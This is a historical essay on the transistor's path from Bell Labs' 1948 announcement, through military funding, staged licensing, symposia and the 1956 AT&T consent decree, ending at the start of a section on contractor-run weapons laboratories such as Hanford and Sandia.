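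The services' discussions among themselves are poorly documented. According to PBS, some officers thought the transistor should stay secret at least until people understood what it could do, but none of them acted. PBS names neither the officers nor a document. Harold Zahl, the chief engineer at the Army's Camp Evans laboratory in New Jersey, may have firmly opposed secrecy. The evidence is Brace's *Anniversary of transistor day*, an exchange on a mailing list for collectors of old computers, in which a participant with a copy of the book *Crystal Fire* summarised its account of Zahl. According to the summary, Zahl assured Bell Labs that researchers funded by the Army did not already have the device, and he was key in ensuring that the Army did not classify it. This is a reader's paraphrase, and much weaker evidence than the book itself.

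The same participant wrote that the Navy had a similar secret development. This is probably the rival Brattain described to Weiner without naming the service. Brattain said that almost immediately after the briefing, word came that a man in one of the military's laboratories had something like the transistor, and that the military wanted to join in the press announcement. Bown and Shockley hurried to the Washington area that week, and Brattain said Shockley quickly proved that the man had nothing of the kind. Brattain was repeating Bell Labs' judgement of its own competitor, and none of these accounts describes the Navy's device. The request to join the announcement suggests that at least some people in the services expected the transistor to become public.

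Brattain seems to have merged two events from that summer when he told Weiner that Benzer had attended the press conference in the auditorium at Murray Hill, the New Jersey site of Bell Labs. The press conference took place in New York, and according to PBS, Benzer attended a demonstration for scientists on 20 July. Brattain is more likely to have been right that the company had thought out the plan for the briefing very thoroughly.

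He also remembered that the government had kept an earlier Bell Labs invention secret. Shortly after news of nuclear fission reached New York, Shockley and his colleague James Fisk worked out how much uranium a reactor would need, and Western Electric applied for a patent. The government kept the application in a secret file for the rest of the war. When officials opened the file, Shockley and Fisk's application had the earliest date, but Western Electric withdrew the claim, partly because others had built the reactor.

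### The announcement and its reception

On 30 June Bown stood beside a giant cutaway model at the company's New York headquarters and explained the transistor to reporters. By then engineers had replaced the plastic wedge with a metal cylinder smaller than a paperclip, in which two fine wires touched a speck of germanium. Reporters heard Bown's voice through headphones, first with amplification and then without it. They also heard an ordinary radio receiver in which transistors had replaced the tubes.

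The popular press showed little interest. *The New York Times* gave the story a few paragraphs on page 46, at the end of its column "The News of Radio". Hoddeson's notes date the item to 30 June, but the reporter wrote that the demonstration took place "yesterday", so it must have appeared on 1 July. The Old Calculator Museum's *Introduction of the Transistor* also gives that date. The *New York Herald Tribune* was more enthusiastic and reported that engineers expected a revolution in the electronics industry. Blattenberger found that the *Madison Eagle*, a local paper, ran the headline "Local Man Invents New Device".

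Engineers and scientists took more notice. On 15 July the *Physical Review* printed three short papers by Bardeen, Brattain and Shockley. In September the trade journal *Electronics* put the three men on its cover. Its article, *The Transistor*, reported a gain of 20 decibels, a hundredfold increase in signal power, and an output of 25 milliwatts, at frequencies up to 10 million cycles a second. It predicted that the transistor would replace tubes in many applications. Brattain recalled that radio enthusiasts made their own transistors from germanium parts before any went on sale. After the press conference, the officers therefore had no real chance of keeping the device secret.

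### Why nobody classified the transistor

AT&T had paid for the work itself, which left the military in a weak legal position to order secrecy. Brattain said the project received no military funds, and other accounts are consistent with this. But the transistor did owe something to the government. History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor* describes a large wartime increase in government spending on semiconductor research, some of it at Bell Labs, which held a meeting on germanium crystals for university and company scientists in April 1945. An official could have used this wartime work as a pretext for secrecy, though no account mentions anyone doing so. The services could also have asked for a delay without any legal power to require one, and AT&T would have found an informal request difficult to refuse. Private funding therefore does not explain why they made no such request.

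The officers may not have seen the device's value. The reporters' reaction a week later makes this plausible, and the version Bown showed was a poor basis for an industry. Riordan and Hoddeson (1997) found that only Western Electric seriously tried to make it in quantity, and that the later junction transistor created the semiconductor business. However, PBS reports that some officers wanted secrecy because nobody yet knew what the transistor could do. The rival claim from a military laboratory also shows that someone grasped the general idea within days, and in 1949 the Army Signal Corps began funding transistor development.

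History of Computer Communications attributes the outcome to the short notice, which it presents as a deliberate move to stop the military from blocking the release. One week would have made it hard for three services to agree. But it was enough time for a military laboratory to make its claim and for Bown and Shockley to travel to Washington and dispute it, so an officer who wanted to object could have done so too.

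Brattain's explanation fits these facts best. An officer asked whether a device should be secret risks blame if he says no and it later helps an enemy, but he risks little by saying yes. Bown did not ask, so an officer who wanted to stop the announcement would have had to raise the matter himself, persuade his superiors, and ask a private company to withhold its own invention. Bell Labs could not be sure that this approach would work, and Brattain said that it would have tried to fight a classification order. The patent, the journal and the newspapers establish the order in which the company acted, but the evidence for its motive is Brattain's recollection 26 years later and histories written after that. An officer's minute or a memorandum by Bown would be better evidence. Bell's case files on the transistor for 1947 to 1949 may contain one, and copies of those files are listed in the American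 Institute of Physics' catalogue of Riordan's papers, *Michael Riordan's research materials for "Crystal Fire"* (2015).

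## Army Signal Corps money and the direction of transistor development, 1949 to 1958

When Ralph Bown demonstrated the transistor to military officers in June 1948, the armed services had not funded it and had no contract giving them a say in it. In 1949 they began paying Bell Labs to develop the device under a Joint Services contract, which they extended through the 1950s. The Army Signal Corps, which supplied the army's communications equipment, administered the contract. Its laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, already had an interest in germanium, and the corps had continued after 1945 to fund the Purdue University group that Bardeen and Brattain feared as a rival (Mowery 2011, *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*).

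Shockley knew that army funding could make a result secret. In a passage from *Crystal Fire* that Mowery quotes, Shockley asked Harold Zahl of the Signal Corps after the June briefing whether the military had put a Top Secret "wrap" on a discovery by army-funded rivals at Purdue. Zahl reassured him that Purdue was probably still six months away. A year later, Bell Labs was taking money from the Signal Corps.

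### The contract and its reports

Daniel Holbrook (1995), a historian who worked in AT&T's archives, described the terms of Bell Labs' military contract. One clause let the government distribute the reports Bell Labs produced under the contract, and these went to other military contractors every quarter. By 1953 the firms with military transistor contracts included General Electric and RCA, which both made transistors. The contract also required Bell Labs to hold a symposium in September 1951, where it described the transistor's properties and uses to industry and the armed services.

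Contract clauses were the usual means of binding private firms to secrecy, but this clause helped to spread information by requiring Bell Labs to report at fixed intervals. Both kinds of clause took some control away from the company. When Bell Labs published in a journal, its managers and patent attorneys chose the date and decided how much to reveal, but the customer could choose who read the contract reports.

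Holbrook also found that it was difficult to tell knowledge the company had paid for from knowledge the government had paid for. Much of it was know-how, the practical knowledge of manufacture that patents and scientific papers often leave out. For example, engineers making the first production transistor, the Type A, had to send electrical pulses through the collector wire to "form" the contact. *The Transistor 1948-1958* (1958), an anniversary issue of the company's magazine, Bell Laboratories Record, said that many aspects of this step were still not understood. An engineer who became better at forming contacts on an army job would naturally use the skill on telephone work. The distinction mattered commercially because the government could pass on what it had paid for to a competitor, while the company could keep or license the rest.

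### What the services wanted

The services wanted small, light electronic equipment that used little power. J. A. Baird, who wrote the magazine's article on military uses, noted that one type of communications company in the Second World War used more than ten tons of batteries in a month. But he thought reliability was the strongest motive. Air defence was coming to depend on computers and radars at remote sites, joined by data links, and a failure in one part could disable the rest.

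Bell Labs began studying military uses of the transistor in about 1951. Its first military equipment to go into production with large numbers of transistors was a pair of Signal Corps sets that sent radar data about aircraft over telephone lines. The smaller set, the TSQ-8, used 200 transistors and 40 vacuum tubes to do roughly the same job as an older set with 370 tubes, at a fifth of the weight and volume.

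Bell Labs built TRADIC, an experimental computer, for the Air Force as a step towards a digital bombing and navigation system. The first version, completed in January 1954, had about 700 transistors and ran almost continuously for two years. Eight or nine transistors failed in that time, a rate of 0.07 per cent per thousand hours. Leprechaun, a later computer in the same programme, ran more than 5,000 transistors on about 20 watts. The same number of common vacuum tubes would have needed at least 2,500 watts just to heat their cathodes, the parts that give off electrons.

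The TRADIC results also illustrate Holbrook's difficulty. The Air Force sponsored the computer, but its two years of data on transistor failures could be just as useful to a telephone company planning transistorized exchanges.

Baird wrote that security regulations kept him from describing many of the military applications, particularly the newest. By 1958, then, Bell Labs could discuss the transistor freely, but not all the equipment it was building with transistors.

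### Factories, output and sales

*The Transistor, Part 3* (2018), a history of the device, describes the first commercial transistors as noisy and limited to low power, and says they failed when exposed to heat, cold or humidity. Two transistors made by the same people in the same way could behave differently, and each cost about eight times as much as a typical vacuum tube. Few commercial customers had reason to buy them while manufacturers were still learning to make better ones.

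After the Korean War began in 1950, the services had a reason to fund transistor production. According to Mowery, by 1953 the Defense Department was funding pilot production lines at AT&T, General Electric, Raytheon, Sylvania and RCA. Military money also helped build a large Western Electric transistor plant in Pennsylvania. Research and development at first received only a small share of federal contracts for semiconductor technology, because production engineering mattered more, but its share had passed 80 per cent by 1959. Mowery suggests that spending on factories may have convinced companies that the government would remain a customer and encouraged them to invest their own money.

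Western Electric began making point-contact transistors at Allentown, Pennsylvania, in 1951 and soon dominated production. Radio-Electronics' *Transistor Production at All-Time High Level* (1952) gave figures from an industry symposium in May of that year:

| Company | Transistors a month, spring 1952 |
|---|---|
| Western Electric | 6,000 |
| Raytheon | 1,000 |
| General Electric | 800 |
| RCA | 400 |
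| All producers | Nearly 8,500 |

History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor* reports that Western Electric and a few other firms had made about 90,000 point-contact transistors by 1952 and sold most of them to the military. At the monthly rate in the table, manufacturers could have made that many in less than a year.

American transistor sales rose from almost nothing in 1952 to $69 million in 1957, when manufacturers sold 29 million transistors. The military share is harder to establish because the available annual figures cover federal purchases of all semiconductor devices, including diodes.

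| Year | Federal share of semiconductor shipments | Shipments to the federal government ($ million) | Shipments to other customers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 38% | 15 | 25 |
| 1956 | 36% | 32 | 58 |
| 1957 | 36% | 54 | 97 |
| 1958 | 39% | 81 | 129 |
| 1959 | 45% | 180 | 216 |
| 1960 | 48% | 258 | 284 |

*The Transistor* says the government's share of transistors alone was much higher but gives no figure. It attributes part of the demand to the Air Force's 1958 decision to use semiconductors in the Minuteman missile. Even so, private customers bought more than half of all semiconductor devices by value in every year of the table. Their purchases included millions of transistors for portable radios, where they could make a battery last up to ten times as long.

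The government paid for a smaller share of research than of output. Mowery, using figures compiled by the economist John Tilton, puts federal money at nearly 25 per cent of the industry's semiconductor research and development in the late 1950s. The federal share at Bell Labs may have been quite different from this industry-wide average. The company was spending heavily itself by then. In 1958 its president, Mervin Kelly, wrote that almost a third of the Laboratories' work for the Bell System, which excludes military work, went into transistor technology.

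### Misa's argument

The historian of technology Thomas Misa argued in "Military Needs, Commercial Realities, and the Development of the Transistor, 1948-1958" (1985) that the armed services helped shape the transistor. A description of the book containing the paper, on the bookseller's site ValoreBooks, credits the Signal Corps with an "entrepreneurial role" in developing the device. The term fits, because the Corps paid for development and factories, found uses for transistors and helped other firms make them. According to Misa, military requirements for frequency, temperature and size favoured some designs over those the telephone system needed.

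AT&T and the military had different needs. A telephone exchange stays in one building for decades, so AT&T needed cheap, long-lasting components. Military equipment had to be light and survive extreme conditions, and the services would pay a high price for it. In 1955 the Air Force approved General Electric's 2N43A, which Semiconductor Museum's *Early Transistor History* describes as the first transistor the Air Force accepted for general use. General Electric had sealed it in an evacuated case so that it worked in a range of harsh environments, whereas Bell Labs' first production model was not sealed against the air.

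The *Bell Laboratories Record* reported that transistors had entered military equipment "sometimes at a faster pace than is possible for commercial systems". Low manufacturing cost mattered a great deal to the telephone system, but Kelly still described it as something that would come when the technology matured.

The point-contact transistor is the best evidence that military money supported a design with a limited future. The services were expanding its production when Bell Labs announced a successor, the junction transistor, in July 1951. Shockley's design replaced the two delicate metal contacts with three layers inside a single crystal. It was quieter and more predictable, and engineers understood its physics much better. Yet the Signal Corps' radar data sets used point-contact transistors for all their digital operations. Baird wrote that the project's schedule kept Bell Labs from replacing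 the remaining tubes with newer devices.

However, the older point-contact transistors were the better choice for some military equipment, even though factories built to make them would soon need new methods. According to IEEE Spectrum, early junction transistors did not work at such high frequencies, which was partly why Bell Labs waited more than a year to announce them. Point-contact transistors also suited circuits that switched on and off, as digital equipment requires. Bell Labs later ran a navy computer with about 1,000 of them at three million pulses a second.

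There is also good evidence that military purchases sped up development. Mowery cites Tilton's estimate that the cost of making early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time cumulative output doubled. At that rate, a transistor that cost $10 to make at first would cost between $3.40 and $5.10 after three doublings. Later commercial customers therefore benefited from what manufacturers had learned on military orders.

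The contracts did not, however, determine which companies would succeed. In 1959 most federal research money in the field went to established electronics companies. Newer firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild received only 22 per cent of the research contracts but made 63 per cent of semiconductor sales. The services probably influenced the market more through their purchases than through the research they funded, and the newer firms often won purchasing contracts.

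Mowery also quotes Franco Malerba's 1985 comparison of the American and European industries. American military support was larger, and more of it went into development inside companies. European governments spent a larger share of their money on research in public and university laboratories, and most of the projects they funded had no connection with commercial products. The comparison suggests that American military money accelerated the industry, although American firms also had a larger home market and could draw on Bell Labs' patents and know-how.

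### Silicon and diffusion

The silicon and diffused transistors, which Bell Labs and its rivals developed in the mid-1950s, test Misa's argument. Each met a clear military need, so they should show whether the services diverted the technology from the needs of the telephone system.

Germanium transistors leak more current as they warm up, because heat frees electrons in the crystal. Above about 75°C, the transistors stop working. This was a serious problem in aircraft, which could go from a desert runway to very cold air within minutes. Electrons in silicon need more energy to break free, so silicon transistors tolerate more heat. But silicon melts at 1,415°C and reacts with almost any container, which made pure crystals hard to produce.

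Texas Instruments, which sold electronic equipment to the military, was the first company to make silicon transistors in quantity. In January 1953 it hired Gordon Teal, who had shown Bell Labs the value of single crystals. He recruited Willis Adcock to lead a group that aimed to produce silicon transistors that could "meet military environmental conditions". Using purified silicon that cost $500 a pound, the group made a working transistor on 14 April 1954. Teal announced it in May at a conference on airborne electronics in Dayton, Ohio. He showed that a record player stopped playing music when its germanium transistor was dipped in hot oil but kept playing when the same was done with a silicon one. The military soon adopted the new transistors for radar and missiles.

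Bell Labs had made a silicon transistor almost three months earlier, on 26 January. The chemist Morris Tanenbaum built it using a method he thought too hard to control in a factory, and the company did not publicise it. *IEEE Spectrum* suggests that managers were waiting for a better process and may have been overconfident. Bell Labs had often kept quiet for months after a breakthrough while it worked out what it could patent. Because it kept quiet this time, a smaller company was able to claim the invention and have the market almost to itself for several years.

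The telephone system also needed silicon, because a switch in an exchange must stop the current when it is off, and germanium transistors leaked too much to do this easily. Military and telephone requirements led to the same material, and Bell Labs and Texas Instruments developed silicon transistors within months of each other. The military's willingness to pay a premium helps explain why Texas Instruments hurried into production, but it did not draw Bell Labs away from the telephone system's needs. Texas Instruments also relied on expertise that Teal had acquired at Bell Labs.

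Diffusion was the better process that Bell Labs had been waiting for. Engineers heated a semiconductor in a furnace and let atoms of another element soak into its surface from a gas. They could set the depth of the new layer precisely by controlling the temperature and time, which let them make the middle layer of the transistor much thinner. Current carriers crossed the thinner layer faster, so the device could work at higher frequencies. Researchers spent years learning why the crystals lost quality in the furnace. The cause was traces of residue left on the surface after etching and washing, and by 1954 Bell Labs had learned to control it. In July 1954 Charles Lee made a diffused germanium transistor that worked at up to 500 million cycles a second, and in March 1955 Tanenbaum made a silicon version that reached 120 million.

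The military then helped put the invention into production. It wanted diffused transistors for the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of Arctic radar stations meant to detect Soviet bombers, and was willing to pay $100 for each. According to *The Transistor, Part 3*, military money offset Bell's high cost of setting up manufacturing. The average transistor sold for about $2.40 in 1957, so few private buyers would have paid $100.

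High frequency was also valuable to the telephone company. R. L. Wallace explained in the *Bell Laboratories Record* that Bell Labs wanted to send calls as rapid pulses, which could travel long distances without the signal gradually deteriorating. The line needed repeaters at short intervals to regenerate the pulses. An experimental vacuum-tube repeater used 18.5 watts to handle 12 conversations, while one with diffused transistors used 0.6 watts and could handle more than 150. Bell Labs had studied tube-based systems and found the cost of power too high for all but a few special cases.

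Wallace wrote after Bell Labs had the device but before telephone companies were using these systems widely, so his article cannot show that AT&T would have paid to manufacture diffused transistors in 1955. But the evidence that military money distorted transistor development is weak in this case, because the telephone system had a strong use for diffused transistors. Military money probably brought them into production earlier than telephone revenue would have, since AT&T needed many low-priced repeaters and could not have justified paying $100 for each transistor.

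## How Bell Labs released its transistor know-how in stages, 1951 to 1956

Bell Labs published the physics of the transistor in July 1948, and from October 1950 anyone could read the main patent. Manufacturers could learn little from either about how to make thousands of devices that behaved alike. Bell Labs passed on this know-how by staged disclosure, releasing different information to different audiences at different dates.

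| Date | What became available | Who could learn or use it |
|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | Three short papers in *Physical Review* on the point-contact transistor | Any reader |
| October 1950 and 1951 | The two main patents, one by Bardeen and Brattain and one by Shockley | Any reader, though only licensees could use the inventions |
| July 1951 | News of the junction transistor | The public |
| 17–21 September 1951 | Transistor theory, the behaviour of the devices, and circuits | Nearly 300 guests, all of them US citizens or cleared by the services |
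| 1951 | *The Transistor*, a 792-page volume on characteristics and applications | Symposium guests and patent licensees |
| From late 1951 | Licences to make and sell transistors | Firms that paid $25,000 |
| 21–29 April 1952 | Manufacturing methods and a factory visit | More than 100 people from about 40 companies |
| 1952 | *Transistor Technology*, two volumes on manufacture | Mainly licensees |
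| January 1956 | Free use of every Bell System patent issued so far | Nearly any applicant |
| 1958 | A three-volume edition of *Transistor Technology* | Anyone who bought it |

### Theory and circuits for an approved audience

The Signal Corps contract of 1949 required Bell Labs to hold a symposium, which the company's magazine described in *1951 Transistor Symposium* (1951). Nearly 300 guests spent five days at Murray Hill. More than 100 came from the army, navy, air force and government agencies, nearly 100 from industrial companies, and others from about twenty universities. Bell Labs had asked the services to nominate their own people and those contractors whose work would benefit.

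The magazine called the material "restricted", in quotation marks, and said this was why every participant was either a US citizen or had been specifically cleared by the services. The attendance rule suggests that the magazine meant the formal grade of classification. The secrecy did not cover the whole site. On 20 September, the fourth day of the meeting, 32 metallurgists from various parts of the world visited the Murray Hill metallurgical laboratory under an American foreign aid programme. The speakers they heard included J. H. Scaff, who later helped edit Bell Labs' volumes on making transistors.

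The programme began with semiconductor physics and went on to amplifiers, oscillators and modulators. Later talks covered the use of transistors in a high-speed computer and circuits for counting, storing and adding binary numbers. None of the listed talks was about how to make a transistor.

Morgan McMahon, who attended as a research engineer for Hughes Aircraft, confirmed this from his notes. He wrote in *The Great Transistor Symposium of 1951* (McMahon, 1990) that the company did not reveal its processing secrets and gave guests very little access to the laboratories where it made devices. The guests did learn a great deal about using transistors. Jack Morton, who led transistor development at Bell Labs, told them that early transistors had varied too much, failed too often and been too hard to design with. He claimed that Bell Labs had overcome these problems well enough for practical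 use at moderate temperatures. Other speakers compared junction and point-contact transistors and gave component values for working circuits.

According to the *Bell Laboratories Record*, Mervin Kelly, by then president of Bell Labs, told the guests that Western Electric could supply improved point-contact transistors in small quantities and that junction transistors should be available for limited experiments by the end of the year. The guests could therefore design equipment around transistors, but they could buy them only from the Bell System or another existing maker.

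Guests later received *The Transistor*. Its catalogue record includes an army contract number, which suggests that the government paid for at least part of the work on it.

### What a licence cost

A firm that wanted to make transistors needed a licence to use Bell's patents. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) describes the terms. The firm paid $25,000 in advance. Bell credited this against later royalties but did not refund it, so a company that never made transistors lost the money. Arnold Engineering, which made magnetic materials, was among the earliest licensees, and there is no evidence that it ever made transistors. The royalty was 5 per cent of the net selling price in 1950, and Bell cut it to 2 per cent in 1953. The advance covered the royalties on a firm's first $500,000 of sales at the original rate, and would have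 covered $1.25 million at the lower one. Bell charged no royalty on transistors for hearing aids, in tribute to Alexander Graham Bell's work for the deaf.

McMahon remembered the $25,000 as the price of attending the 1951 symposium, probably mistakenly. Universities and government agencies attended, and the armed services had nominated many of the guests. PBS's *Sharing the Technology* (1999) says that Bell announced the fee at the symposium for companies that wanted to learn how to build the transistor. Hughes signed its licence in April 1952, so McMahon may have combined the two events.

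A 1982 AT&T letter, which the company's historian found for EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75*, lists 35 transistor licensees and the dates they signed. They include Texas Instruments, Raytheon, IBM, Philips and Siemens. Thirty-three had signed by the end of April 1952, if the March 1953 date beside one firm's name is an error for 1952, as EEJournal believes. Fourteen of them signed that April, the month Bell Labs taught its licensees how to make transistors.

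### The licensees' symposium of April 1952

Accounts of the second symposium disagree about how many companies attended. PBS gives 26, from the United States and abroad, and other histories give 40. The company's official history, which EEJournal quotes, counts 26 American and 14 foreign licensees, so PBS probably mistook the number of American firms for the total. A typed list from 1952 names 37 companies, 25 of them American, and four people whose companies are unknown. Some of those four may have come from the three firms needed to reach 40. The list falls to 33 companies if five subsidiaries of the International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation count as one.

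Not every attendee had paid the fee. General Electric and Westinghouse are on the attendance list but not among the 1952 licensees, probably because they already had agreements with Bell to use each other's patents. The Computer History Museum's *Bell Labs Licenses Transistor Technology* also names RCA and Sony as participants, but neither is on the typed list, and Sony did not take a licence until 1953.

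The two figures for the length of the meeting agree if one counts working days and the other counts calendar days. Bell's history describes six days at Murray Hill and two at Western Electric's plant in Allentown. The typed list dates the symposium from 21 to 29 April, which is nine calendar days. The 21st was a Monday, so the first six days ended on Saturday, and the last two were Monday and Tuesday, after a free Sunday.

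The visitors learned manufacturing techniques, including much that was not in the patents, and saw them in use at Allentown. One of the most important was zone refining, a way to purify germanium that William Pfann had devised at Bell Labs. An engineer moves a heater slowly along a bar of germanium so that a short molten section travels from one end to the other. Most impurities dissolve more readily in the liquid than in the solid, so the molten section carries them along and leaves purer germanium behind it. After one pass, the concentration of an impurity at distance x from the starting end is

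C = C₀[1 − (1 − k)e^(−kx/l)]

where C₀ is the original concentration, l is the length of the molten section and k is the ratio of the impurity's concentration in the freezing solid to that in the liquid. If k is 0.1, the starting end has a tenth of the original impurity after one pass and about a seventieth after two. The engineer can repeat the process and cut off the dirty end.

Bell Labs had kept zone refining quiet for almost two years. According to one later account, it did so at the military's request. The Computer History Museum dates the technique to 1951, which would make that period shorter. It is also unclear whether the military agreed to the release or Bell Labs went ahead without its approval.

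Guests at the 1951 symposium, which covered theory and circuits, needed American citizenship or a clearance. The second symposium, seven months later, taught companies that had bought licences how to make transistors, including companies from Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. The 1951 rule served government secrecy, while Bell Labs used the manufacturing know-how to give its licences value.

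Nagler and colleagues mention one visitor, Jack Kilby, whose employer, Centralab, had taken a licence. Kilby later became one of the two inventors of the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of semiconductor.

### Ma Bell's Cookbook

After the symposium, Bell Labs bound the material into two volumes called *Transistor Technology*, which PBS says became known as "Mother Bell's Cookbook". The museum's caption for the 1951 volume, *The Transistor*, is *Ma Bell's Cookbook*, and Nagler and colleagues use the nickname for Bell's symposium books as a group. The nickname suits *Transistor Technology* better, because it covered how to make the devices, while *The Transistor* covered their characteristics and uses.

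In 1958, six years after Bell taught its transistor methods to its first licensees, D. Van Nostrand published *Transistor Technology*, edited by Bridgers, Scaff and colleagues (1958), in three volumes totaling nearly 1,800 pages. Anyone could now buy the instructions, and engineers in the Soviet Union were among those who used the volumes. By then the move to silicon and diffusion was making some of the methods out of date.

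### The antitrust suit and the decree of 1956

The Justice Department was suing AT&T throughout the period in which the company licensed the transistor. In January 1949 it had charged AT&T with monopolising the manufacture and sale of telephone equipment. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues report in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017) that Bell's telephone companies handled 98 per cent of long-distance facilities and 85 per cent of local ones, and bought all their equipment from Western Electric. Western Electric therefore made over 90 per cent of the country's telephone equipment. The government also accused AT&T of refusing to license its patents, or of using them to control other manufacturers.

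In its antitrust suit, the government asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies, to make AT&T buy equipment by competitive bidding, and to make the Bell System license all its patents at reasonable royalties. Early in 1952, a few months before the licensees' symposium, the Defense Department helped AT&T get the suit frozen on the ground that Bell was needed for the Korean War. After Eisenhower took office, AT&T pressed the government to drop the case. Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked the company to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in the spring of 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric from the Bell System would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

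The two sides settled on 24 January 1956 with a court-approved consent decree. AT&T kept Western Electric, but in return it had to license every patent issued before the decree free of charge to any applicant except RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, which had their own agreements with it. It could charge reasonable royalties for patents issued later. The main transistor patents, from 1950 and 1951, therefore became free, but any patents on the new diffused transistors that had not yet been granted did not. PBS's *Deciding to Share* (1999) says that the decree covered all of Bell's technology at reasonable royalties, which is true only of patents issued after the decree. The Bell System also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

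The decree freed 7,820 patents, 1.3 per cent of all those in force in the United States, but it did not require Bell Labs to teach anyone how to use them. A House subcommittee investigated the settlement and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit", because AT&T still controlled its only important supplier.

### How much the decree helped other inventors

Watzinger and colleagues measured the decree's effect by counting how often later patents cited Bell's. Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, even when they no longer have to pay to use them. The study took 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949, when AT&T did not yet know about the suit and so could not have adjusted its patenting in response. It compared them with 70,180 patents owned by others, from the same years and technical classes, that had received the same number of citations by 1949. Citations to the two groups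 rose and fell together from 1949 to 1954, so the matching seems sound.

Citations by other companies to Bell's patents then rose by 17 per cent over the first five years, an increase of about 1,000 citations. The increase began in 1955, before the decree, which fits with AT&T's offer in 1954 to license its patents. It ended around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent, and large, old companies by only about 6 per cent.

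All of the measurable increase was outside telecommunications, the industry the suit was about. About 42 per cent of the freed patents mainly concerned telephones and telegraphs. Rivals could now copy these inventions but still had no good way to sell the results, because Bell's telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. In the journal version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion and found that the increase in other industries lasted.

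Citations are an imperfect measure, since patent examiners add some of them and many inventors never apply for a patent. The estimate that the additional patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in modern dollars is much less certain than the number of additional patents. The contrast between telecommunications and other fields is stronger evidence, because a general change in how people cited patents would not easily explain it.

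Nagler and colleagues applied the same method to the 1952 transistor licences, using 72 patents by researchers who had worked on the device. They had started with 110 patents and dropped 27 because wartime secrecy orders had delayed their publication. The government had kept about a quarter of this group's patents secret for a time, although the group includes some semiconductor work unrelated to the transistor. Citations to the remaining patents rose by about 135 per cent compared with similar patents by others. Citations did not rise further when the decree removed the royalties in 1956. Nagler and colleagues conclude that access to the patents and training mattered more than the royalty rate.

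Companies that had attended the symposia increased their citations most in proportion to their earlier patenting, but inventors who had not attended accounted for most of the total. The study could not fully separate the effect of the licence from that of the accompanying training. It also acknowledges that no other patent is really comparable to the transistor's and that the licences may have brought forward inventions that someone would have made anyway. The sample is much smaller than the one used for the decree, so the exact figure of 135 per cent is less certain than the large jump after 1952.

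### Why Bell Labs taught other companies

The usual explanation for this openness is that AT&T feared the antitrust suit. According to PBS, Kelly wanted to show that the company shared its inventions willingly. Nagler and colleagues cite later writers who thought managers did not want to draw attention to the company's power by charging high prices. The timing of another licence supports this explanation. The government had accused AT&T of withholding vacuum-tube patents from the telegraph industry. According to the *Bell Laboratories Record*, an agreement that took effect on 15 September 1951, two days before the symposium, gave Western Union the right to use all Bell System patents in wire telegraphy.

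However, the 5 per cent transistor royalty was near the top of the 1 to 6 per cent range that Bell generally charged before the decree. Fear of the suit also does not explain the teaching, because the government had asked the court for licences on reasonable terms and had not asked Bell Labs to show competitors around its factory.

The wish to learn from other companies explains the teaching better. Morton told the magazine *Electronics* in 1968 that Bell Labs could not make all the technical contributions itself and that it was "in our interest to spread it around". AT&T would use transistors throughout the telephone network, so it would gain from cheaper and better ones, whoever made them. It also risked little, because the licensees could not take its telephone business. This evidence is weaker for being late. Morton spoke 16 years after the symposium, when the policy had plainly succeeded,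 and the internal memoranda that Nagler and colleagues cite for the same motive were written about a decade after the event. In 1951 Kelly gave the guests a different reason, that Bell Labs wanted engineers to find uses for the transistor, "particularly in military projects".

Kelly's reason is the most convincing one for the 1951 symposium, since the military services had paid for transistor development and chosen many of the guests. They also wanted more than one supplier, and were soon paying for production lines at several companies. It is less clear that they were behind the second symposium, because about a third of the companies on the 1952 list were foreign and the American forces did not need British or Swedish transistor makers. If the military did ask Bell Labs to withhold zone refining, it wanted to keep secret a method that its own suppliers needed.

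Morton gave another reason in the same interview, saying that Bell "couldn't keep it to ourselves". There was good evidence for this by 1951, when rivals in Paris and radio amateurs had already made their own devices. But Bell Labs had withheld its manufacturing methods from nearly 300 interested guests in September 1951 and had protected zone refining for longer. It could therefore keep know-how secret for a year or two, but probably not for a decade. That gave the company a reason to sell instruction while it was still scarce. It collected $25,000 from each of 35 licensees, or $875,000 in total. This was a small sum for a company with $5.3 billion in annual revenue, so money was probably not the main reason for the sale.

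## Companies that ran secret government laboratories: Hanford, Oak Ridge and Sandia

In April 1952, while Bell Labs was teaching its licensees to make transistors, AT&T was also managing Sandia Laboratory in New Mexico, which did secret engineering work on nuclear weapons. Sandia was a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, meaning that the government owned and paid for it while a private company staffed and managed it.

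The United States began relying on this arrangement during the Second World War, when the army needed factories for the atomic bomb and had nobody to run them. Private operators also kept the sites free of government purchasing rules and salary scales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab*.

The government owned the land, buildings and equipment. The company employed the staff, most of whom stayed when the operator changed. Jack Healy, a radiation safety specialist, told the Department of Energy in 1994 that he had worked at Hanford for DuPont and stayed when General Electric took over. The government repaid the company's costs and usually promised to cover claims for injury or damage. The Atomic Energy Commission decided what happened to inventions. It also controlled what anyone could publish, because data on making nuclear weapons and their materials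 were Restricted Data, which the law kept secret.

| Site | Main work | Companies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | DuPont from 1942, General Electric from 1946 to the mid-1960s, then several others |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (research laboratory) | Reactor research and radioactive materials | Monsanto from 1945, Union Carbide from 1948, Martin Marietta from 1984 |
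| Sandia, New Mexico | Engineering the non-nuclear parts of weapons | AT&T from 1949, Martin Marietta from 1993 |

### Hanford and Oak Ridge

DuPont at first refused to run Hanford. The army persisted, and the company agreed out of patriotism for a payment of one dollar, according to the federal appeals court ruling *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (9th Cir. 2008). DuPont had reason to avoid a profit because critics between the world wars had called it a merchant of death for its earnings from munitions.

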